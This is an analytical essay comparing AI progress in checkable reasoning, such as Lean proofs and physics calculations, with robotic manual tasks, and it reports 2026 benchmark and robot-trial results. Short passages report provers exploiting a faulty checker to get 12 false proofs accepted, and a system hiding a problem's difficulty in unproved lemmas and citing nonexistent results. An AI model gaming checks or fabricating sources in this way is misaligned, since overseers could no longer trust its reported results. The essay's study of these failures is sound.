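Developers trained Qwen2.5, a widely used language model from China, on 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 13.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to read them. By comparison, RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations would take about 90 days to play back if each lasted a minute. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also arrived at 100,000 years and described the shortfall as a data gap of that length.

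The comparison is crude. A minute of video contains far more information than a minute of reading, though much of it is repeated views of the same table. Collections of robot data have also grown since 2023. No child needs 100,000 years of practice to learn to tighten a nut, so the gap measures how far robots are from learning the way language models do. A better way of learning might need much less data.

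More demonstrations help, but some help much more than others. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues varied how many places, objects and demonstrations a robot learned from, then tested it in new places and on new objects. Performance improved along a fairly regular curve as they added places and objects. Once they had enough demonstrations for each place or object, further ones made little difference. This is encouraging for a developer with a modest budget who wants a robot to do one simple task in many kitchens, but less so for plumbing, where variety is expensive. Recording a thousand different sinks requires getting into a thousand homes, which is harder than paying operators to repeat a task in one laboratory all year.

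### Practice in simulation

A simulator offers a way round the shortage. It calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, and developers can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time. A dropped glass reappears on the table as soon as the program resets. In principle, this lets a robot make many quick attempts without lasting damage, as Lean does for a prover.

Contact between objects is hard to simulate. A simulator can calculate a robot arm's path through empty air very well, because it depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as the weight of each part and the force of each motor. When the gripper closes on a nut, the outcome depends on friction, which varies with grease, dirt, wear and corrosion. A seized nut stays still as the force rises, then gives way all at once. Rubber seals and fingertips change shape under pressure, but many simulators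 treat objects as perfectly rigid to save computation. A millimetre's error hardly matters in the air, but at the edge of a thread it can make the nut go on crooked and jam.

A robot may therefore learn movements that work only in the simulator. Developers try to prevent this by randomly varying the friction, weights and sizes during training, hoping that the real values fall within the range. That works only for the variations they thought to include. If nobody has modelled a corroded thread, the robot will first encounter one during a real repair.

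When a problem was mistranslated into Lean, AlphaProof practised on a different theorem, but everything it learned from that theorem was still true, because a step that is legal in Lean is a legal step in the proof. A simulation can differ from the real thing, so a robot trained on a wrong simulation of a nut may be practising on something that doesn't exist.

### What repetition is worth

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a difficult lemma on each independent try. The chance that 5,000 tries all fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. A perfect checker picks out a proof that works, and the user never sees the thousands that don't. Checking adds little time. In Ganguly and colleagues' runs, Lean took only about 9% of the time, while the model's own writing took 86%.

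Real attempts are not independent, however. On a set of 450 graduate-level problems about random processes, the same system proved 68.2% at the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, one more independent try at each failure would have raised this to about 90%. Restarting the unsolved problems raised it only to 78.7%, and 93 of the 96 that remained involved objects that Lean's library does not yet define. Repetition helps mainly with problems that are already within the system's reach. Sometimes restarts do better than independent attempts would, because they can build on partial work. Of 24 recent competition problems, the system proved 5 in its first recorded runs and 22 in the end.

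The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose again that one try in 1,000 is right, but that the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. In 1,000 tries it will accept about one correct proof and ten incorrect ones, so an accepted proof has only a 9% chance of being right. The rarer correct proofs are, the lower the checker's error rate has to be. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. Kripner and Straka ran into this problem when an older tool for running Lean one step at a time skipped part of the verification. Their prover found 12 false proofs that the tool accepted. Lean itself rejected the one they printed, and they now check every finished proof separately.

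In physical jobs, by contrast, errors accumulate. If a repair has 50 steps and no error can be undone, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the whole job 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, it will complete the job 8% of the time. To complete 90% of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors can't be undone. If the 95% robot could notice each failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, it would get each step right 99.75% of the time and finish 88% of jobs. A robot that recovers from mistakes can therefore finish more jobs than one that makes far fewer mistakes but can't recover from them. However, some mistakes, such as stripping a thread, don't allow the second try that a robot gets after dropping a spanner.

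The same difference explains why a video of a robot succeeding is weaker evidence of ability than a successful proof. Newman warns that a robot demonstration may show the one success in 100 attempts, while a customer would also have to deal with the 99 failures.

### The argument from verification

For reasons like these, Epoch AI predicted in a 2025 essay that reasoning models would become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks". Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Pure reasoning tasks are those for which the model's training text contains a lot of relevant information and a program can check solutions with little computation. Mathematical proof meets both conditions, but controlling a robot arm meets neither very well. The essay noted that a single attempt at loading a dish can take several minutes, so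 the training algorithm gets very little to learn from.

The essay gave a probability of about three in five that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than any top mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. It predicted that most economically valuable skills would lag, including many that involve no physical work, such as video editing. Instructions for using the software are easy to find, but hardly anything explains in usable detail what makes a cut good, and judging a particular cut requires an expensive human opinion.

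Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a blog post the same year. According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI to do a task depends on how easily the result can be checked. He thought a task was best suited to training if people agree on what a good answer is and if checks are quick, can run in parallel, give consistent results, and show how good an answer is, beyond whether it passes. Lean has all of these properties except the last, since a proof is either complete or it isn't. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to make up for this by having a cheaper model rank unfinished proofs against each other. Their basic system solved the same problems without the ranking, which suggests that partial credit is unnecessary if the model is strong enough to succeed occasionally.

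In 2013 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers do well at problems with measurable criteria for success, because programmers can then write rules for every contingency. Learning systems don't need those rules, but Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that clear criteria still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier. He advised forecasters to pay less attention to what AI can already do and more to what a task demands, including how much data exists and what it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

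The essay's prediction that reliable agents for operating ordinary computer software would arrive significantly later than strong reasoning models has held up less well than its other predictions. By September 2026, according to Williams, OpenAI was showing videos of its GPT-6 Astra model formatting legal documents and navigating a government website. Such videos may make a product look better than it is, but they suggest that the lag was fairly short. This is consistent with the verification argument, since developers can copy a virtual computer, reset it after each attempt and often write a program to check the result. That explanation would be more convincing if someone had given it beforehand. It also implies that developers can make a task easier to check by building an environment for practising it.

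### A cheap check on an expensive attempt

Plumbing repairs are easy to check, which seems at first to contradict the argument. After replacing a valve, the plumber closes the system, raises the pressure and watches the gauge. If the pressure drops, there is a leak. The test is objective and takes only a few minutes, so if ease of checking were all that mattered, plumbing would be nearly as easy to automate as mathematics.

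What differs is the cost of the attempts. With proofs, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does this sum for difficult open problems, where an attempt costs $300 and 3% succeed, and gets about $10,000 per solution. For a repair, the failures cost money too. If an attempt costs c, a check costs k, a failure does damage d and a proportion p of attempts succeed, then

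average cost of a success = (c + k + (1 − p) × d) ÷ p.

In an invented example, a prover succeeds once in 1,000 tries at 10 cents each, with free checks and no damage from failures, so a proof costs $100 on average. A robot replaces a valve correctly nine times in ten, at $20 an attempt and $1 a check, but each failure causes $2,000 of water damage, so a successful repair costs about $246 on average. The robot succeeds 900 times as often as the prover, but each success costs more than twice as much, mostly because of the water damage.

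The pressure test also gives less information than Lean. It comes at the end, so it may reveal a leak but not which movement caused it. It can't detect a cracked tile or a joint that will fail next winter. In training, one slow attempt therefore yields a single pass or fail for hundreds of movements.

Suppose a company set up 100 practice benches, each with a valve and a robot that needed ten minutes per attempt. Running day and night, the robots would make 14,400 attempts a day. At that rate, they would need 15 years to make one attempt for each of AlphaProof's 80 million statements. Someone would also have to keep replacing worn parts, and practising on clean valves at a convenient height would teach the robots little about a corroded one behind a waste pipe. Even this sort of practice is limited for turning a frail patient in bed, since a developer can let a robot drop a dummy repeatedly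 but can never let it drop a person.

### Reasoning that nothing can check

Legal argument poses the reverse difficulty. It requires no manual work and there are plenty of examples to learn from, but no program can tell whether an argument is right. Models still write legal prose fluently, so some kinds of competence don't require a checker. Abundant examples are enough to teach a model to write much as lawyers do, but it is less clear whether the model can get better than its examples.

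Epoch AI thought it plausible that reasoning models would greatly improve legal writing, because readers can often recognise a good argument even when nobody can prove it correct. Another model could then judge the arguments. This approach has worked in mathematics. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a system that uses a trained model instead of Lean to judge proofs written in ordinary language, and the system scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 olympiad problems. But competition problems have settled answers, so developers can test the judging model against them. In law, a judging model may end up measuring how persuasive an argument is, and a system that makes thousands of attempts will find arguments that the model rates highly, whether or not they are sound.

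Mathematics gives some idea of the danger. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their system's failures and found that it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a minor lemma that restated the problem. In other cases it relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. A hurried reader might miss either fault, but Lean exposes both by leaving the lemma marked as unproved.

Strategic decisions are harder still to learn from. A company settles a particular lawsuit or enters a particular market only once, the outcome arrives years later and depends partly on luck, and nobody can rerun events with the opposite choice. If the verification argument is correct, models should give advice about as good as the best they have read but have trouble surpassing it. This is still a prediction, and it is hard to test because the same lack of feedback makes it hard to tell which human strategists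 are good.

Even in mathematics, the quick automated check covers only part of the work. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because the Lean translation had left out a condition. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them".

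### Where the line falls

A machine learns fastest where each attempt takes little time and money, and where it can try many times from the same starting point and find out reliably whether it succeeded. Proofs meet all three conditions. Work on the valve meets only the last, and the lawsuit meets none. These cases suggest that the three conditions may matter more than whether a task is mental or physical.

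A better test is a physical task that a machine can attempt, check and reset quickly without help. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported that up to 14 robot arms had spent two months picking objects out of bins. Each arm reached in, closed its gripper, checked automatically whether it had caught anything, and dropped the object back. Nobody had to demonstrate a grasp, and a failure took only a few seconds. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts, and a neural network trained on them became steadily better at grasping, even with unfamiliar objects. Grasping is an old skill that infants master, so on the evolutionary account it should be among the hardest for machines. The robots could practise it hundreds of thousands of times because dropping an object back into the bin reset the task.

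Video editing belongs with repair rather than proof, though it is done entirely on a screen. The old division between mental and physical work is still a fair first approximation, because most physical attempts take minutes and many cause damage. It is least reliable for physical work that resets itself, as in a warehouse, and for mental work that only an experienced person can judge.

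## Tests of AI on theorem-proving and other reasoning

If machines learn fastest where attempts are easy to make and can be checked reliably, they should have advanced furthest in mathematics, and by the end of 2026 they had. AlphaProof's near-gold score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad is now mainly of historical interest. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Developers have since turned to problems that professional mathematicians find hard.

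FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can occupy a specialist for weeks. When Epoch AI introduced the level in 2025, the best models solved only a few of them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% in September 2026. It lists a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress. Open problems don't have this limit, and no model can have seen their answers during training.

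### Points in a plane

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős wanted to know how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. On a finer grid, where five steps make one unit, most points have 12 partners one unit away, because moving three steps across and four up covers the same distance as moving five across. This gives about 6n pairs. Grids where more combinations of steps cover one unit give more pairs, but the total still grows only slightly faster than n.

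Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any ε above zero, however small, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε), up to a constant factor (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The AI's counterexample beats this limit for some fixed ε. The mathematician Will Sawin then found an explicit exponent of 1.014114. Ignoring a constant factor, that gives only 1.2 times n pairs for a million points, and n has to reach about 10⁷¹ before it gives ten times n. An arrangement that large could not be drawn, but the advantage grows without limit, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The construction replaces the grid with points from ever larger number systems, which algebraists had studied since the 1960s for other reasons.

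Both people and programs checked the result. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians published a simplified and slightly more general version of the proof that specialists can follow. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that takes two earlier theorems as given. The researchers compared both theorems with the published originals by hand. Another system, Aleph Prover, independently produced a Lean version about twice as long that relies on the same two theorems.

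### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, an error of 130. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. For a million, that square root is 1,000. Yates (2026) writes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years and that there was a $1 million prize for a proof.

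In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they can lie. Human experts had worked out how the proof functioned.

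On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had discovered with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it slop (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

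Yates noted that experts still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. A faulty statement allowed the spurious disproof of the Poincaré conjecture. The risk is small here because people can read the statement, which is only a few lines long, however long the proof is. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not much about why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes one of them, Kevin Buzzard, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

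### Other open problems

Some of the year's other results are much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture holds that if a transformation built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial transformation can undo it. By July, a counterexample from Anthropic's Fable model had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

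The matrix multiplication exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Decades of research had brought it down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October, OpenAI published a method that needs about n^2.25 operations, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), outside researchers re-proved the faster method, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

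On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude built an operator that maps no such part into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, adds that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

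It is less clear how much credit the machines deserve in every case. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the proof's origins were disputed and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Alpöge is also a professional mathematician, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The results are good evidence that machines can do the hardest parts of proving a theorem, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same problems or approaches without experts.

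### A physicist's day of work

AI's success in mathematics might depend on having the proof checker Lean to reject bad attempts. Physics has no equivalent, so for *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations. Without AI, a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, and changes the original paper's five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt the equations and write a program that solves them and handles the points where they break down. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

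With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right at a total cost of $116, or $2.33 each. Without the web it got 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Weaker models made mistakes that an expert would spot, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra at first appeared to fail several more problems, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them. The one problem it really failed was to find an equation to fit a given curve, which none of the five models managed.

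Chandra and colleagues marked only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, warns that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. The reference answers can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that got all 99 right would have scored only 84%.

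AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues think this is because a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and chosen a question about it. In their experience, agents that must invent problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting. The physicists admit they can't quantify these impressions.

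### Coffee mugs and neon signs

Models that can do all this still fail some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, each of which at least one model had answered wrongly. One is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to give the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. People answered one question from each group, usually in a minute or so, and were right 90.8% of the time.

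On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, so they did at least as well as the people. Kelly and colleagues then counted how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. On average, the five models did this for 85.8% of groups. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right, so it isn't certain that people are more consistent.

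Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models in the study. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. This is partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. But extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, since it is of little use once a model has misread the picture. When the researchers reduced the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions.

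Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the types people did best on and models did worst on. This result may not support the inversion claim, because the researchers kept only questions that made some model fail and favoured those where a failure would seem absurd. Such selection can produce a negative correlation by itself, as with the famous examples of Moravec's paradox.

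The results fit Moravec's narrower contrast between reasoning and perception, and they show that it can appear in tests that don't involve a robot. The gap may not last, though, because the best model in the study, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all 16 answers right for 98.3% of the mathematical groups and 90.2% of the visual ones.

### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as architectural drawings and animations. The best agent at the time produced work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the best reported result, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. These projects are done entirely on a computer, so a lack of hands can't explain the failures.

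Astra's scores on different tests show how uneven one model can be. AutomationBench is one of the tests of professional work in OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Research calculations in physics | 98% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Easy questions, one try | 96.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Easy questions, all 16 answers right | 83.4% |
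| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | About 21% |

The percentages aren't on a common scale, because each test's designers chose how hard to make it. Still, few people would guess that a model able to do a physicist's day of work for $2.33 would fail about four in five freelance projects. The argument from verification probably explains this, since no program can check for an agent whether a client would accept an animation.

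### Missing failures and checkable answers

Solved problems attract more attention than failed attempts. A developer that announces ten solutions may have tried twelve problems or a thousand, and without that count nobody can estimate the chance that its system will solve the next one. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives an unusually full count for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that mathematicians tried on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8.

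Test designers also prefer questions that are easy to mark. The rules in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a mathematics test, require a unique answer that nobody could guess, such as a number or a polynomial, and rule out proofs. Chandra and colleagues likewise converted formulas into numbers. The tests therefore leave out much of what researchers do. Designers also commonly select questions that models get wrong, which makes the models look worse. The Leipzig test accepted only questions that at least two of five models got wrong, so a low score may partly reflect how contributors chose the questions.

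A more basic objection is that the purpose of solving problems is to gain understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. A machine can now supply the solution without that process. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false verdicts will harm the subject.

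Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take a stricter view than the medallists. They argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the 17 million lines don't count as one.

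For a forecaster, this is mostly a disagreement about what a mathematician's job is. Machines have taken over a large part of it if the job is to establish which statements are true, but if it is to understand why they are true, the Riemann proof has created more work than it has saved. The unit distance result falls in between, because the AI found the counterexample and nine people made it understandable.

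### Whether the domains are still closed

Narayanan argued that machines reason well only in closed domains, where somebody has specified all the rules. Theorem-proving in Lean can't rebut this, because Lean is about as closed as a domain can be. The physics problems are a better test because their wording is terse and sometimes leaves conventions unstated, so a model has to work out what the question means and which methods apply. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, could not do either.

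ARC-AGI-3 tests the charge more directly. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Astra did this by turning its observations into compact logical rules. That method suits games, which run on a few exact rules, but it might work less well for physical repairs, such as fixing a corroded valve.

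The original charge no longer holds, because models now succeed at tasks where nobody has given them the rules. A narrower version is harder to dismiss, because in every test where models score above 95%, somebody else has set a definite goal and a marker can tell whether the model reached it. Models do much worse at freelance projects, which have vaguer goals. But the best score on those projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so even the narrower charge may soon be out of date.

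## Trials of robots on manual tasks

A model can prove theorems and win unfamiliar games without a body, but it needs one to replace a valve or turn a patient in bed. Nobody has yet built a robot body that matches a person's, and the hands are the hardest part to build.

### Hands, touch and reflexes

A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom (the separate ways its joints can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Newman notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but none comes close to combining a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single robotic fingertip, but none has made such tiny sensors survive heavy use. Many robots have only a gripper with two fingers that open and close, instead of a hand.

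A plumber tightening a nut behind a pipe often can't see the nut and has to feel whether the thread has caught. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that firms won't make humanoid robots dexterous by training them on videos of people at work, because videos don't record what the hands feel.

Manual tasks can also require robots to react quickly. A glass that slides off a worktop 90 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. People usually feel a glass begin to slip and tighten their grip before it has moved far. Soft and floppy materials also demand quick reactions, according to Newman, because a half-folded shirt can shift suddenly.

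Newman's list of what robots lack also includes abilities that have little to do with hands. A robot has to pick out an object in a cluttered room, plan the order of a job, change the plan when a bolt sticks, and know how much help a particular nursing-home resident needs. A foundation model might give a robot these abilities, but until September 2026 few people expected one to control the arm as well.

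### The robot Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes an attempt by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops vision-language-action models (VLAs). The company fine-tuned a model based on its π0.6 on recordings of each chore, using less than nine hours of recordings for most chores. The robot won gold for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and silver for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. It couldn't do the other two gold tasks because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool.

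The robot could win a medal without being reliable. On average, it succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. These results are better evidence than most demonstration videos because an outsider chose the tasks and the company published its failure rate, although the company also ran the trials.

The engineers tried the same chores with an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robots. It completed none of them and averaged 9% progress. Physical Intelligence concluded that large-scale training on robot data was essential and attributed Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data.

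RoboDojo, a public benchmark, compares specialised models from many developers. Its main part has 42 simulated tasks, each attempted 50 times. On 10 September 2026 its leaderboard listed 40 specialised models. The best, DM0.5, had an average success rate of 19.3% across five categories of task, while π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, had 6.9%. Specialised models were therefore still failing most of the time when a general-purpose model overtook them.

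### A language model steers the arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Williams recounts that its skill at 3D modelling led people to wonder whether it could control a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth painting was remarkably good.

In robotics, a "policy" is whatever turns a robot's observations into movements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested whether a language model could serve as one without further training. On each turn, the model receives the instruction, three camera images and numbers for each gripper's position, angle and opening. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the images. It replies with a target, such as a point in space, an angle of approach and a closed gripper.

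Conventional software then moves the arm. It calculates how far each joint must rotate for the gripper to reach the target, a standard geometric calculation called inverse kinematics. If the arm can't reach the target, the software rejects it. Otherwise, it sends the joints 25 commands a second. The model then receives new images and the gripper's final distance from the target, and chooses again, for up to 100 turns. The software isn't trained on objects, so the model has to choose where to reach, from which side and when to let go.

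Google's SayCan had a language model choose from a fixed set of ready-made skills, which may have limited it. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a data company. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it chose predefined movements based on text descriptions. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it worked from camera images and controlled the arms directly, compared with 30% for a conventional control program.

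In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RoboDojo, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 specialised models. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.9% with the same software and instructions, so the software doesn't explain the gap between them. The comparison with the specialised models is less fair, because only the language models received a text describing each task and how it was scored. Astra's lead was brief, but it shocked roboticists, who had spent years collecting demonstrations for models that did worse.

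The average hides an odd pattern of strengths, as some of the tasks show.

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest possible number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Match an opponent's mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

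Astra solved equations far more often than it built towers. This is the contrast Moravec described, but within a single machine. In the mahjong task, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the move. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one. But the specialised models had the opposite pattern, so how hard a task is for a robot depends on which model controls the arm.

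Astra could also adjust to changes in its camera images and coordinate axes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight pick-up tasks that it had already done. It succeeded at all eight with the images upside down, and at four with the directions of its axes reversed. In one of those four, it wrote that it had mixed up forward and back. With one attempt per task, the results show that such corrections happen but not how often.

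### The bowl and the puzzle piece

A group called Robocurve tested Astra on a real robot arm, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Toddlers also learn to drop a block into a container before they can do a shape puzzle, so the harder task here is the same for humans and the machine.

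Experiments by Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, suggest why the puzzle piece is so much harder. The researchers compared Astra's estimates of how far away objects were with the true distances, and in three examples the average error was between 2 and 4 centimetres. A robot can be off by that much and still put an object in a bowl, but it can't fit a piece into a slot. On four difficult simulated tasks, Astra's success rate rose from 47.5% with ordinary images to 67.5% when the researchers supplied exact depths, so poor judgement of distance explained only part of the difficulty.

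Astra can make up for some of its errors by looking again, if a camera can see the right spot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials on eight real robots. In one task, Astra had to put a flower in a vase. On a one-armed robot, the gripper held the stem from above and the wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, so the flower ended up on the table. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera pointed at the vase, then put the flower in. A model trained on demonstrations would have had little chance to learn this, because human operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera.

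In the same trials, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick and place rigid objects. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts on one robot and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug across three robots. Eleven attempts is a small sample, since a robot that could insert a plug one time in five would still fail 11 times in a row about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern. Astra was reliable at basic picking and placing, but its success rate over all their real-robot tasks was 40%, and it failed some tasks every time. Its success rate was 11.1% in simulated tasks designed to require exact alignment and coordinated turning.

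Some of these failures happen because the robot has no sense of touch. Zhou and colleagues tested five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, with and without touch-sensor readings.

| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch readings alone | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as numbers | 50% |

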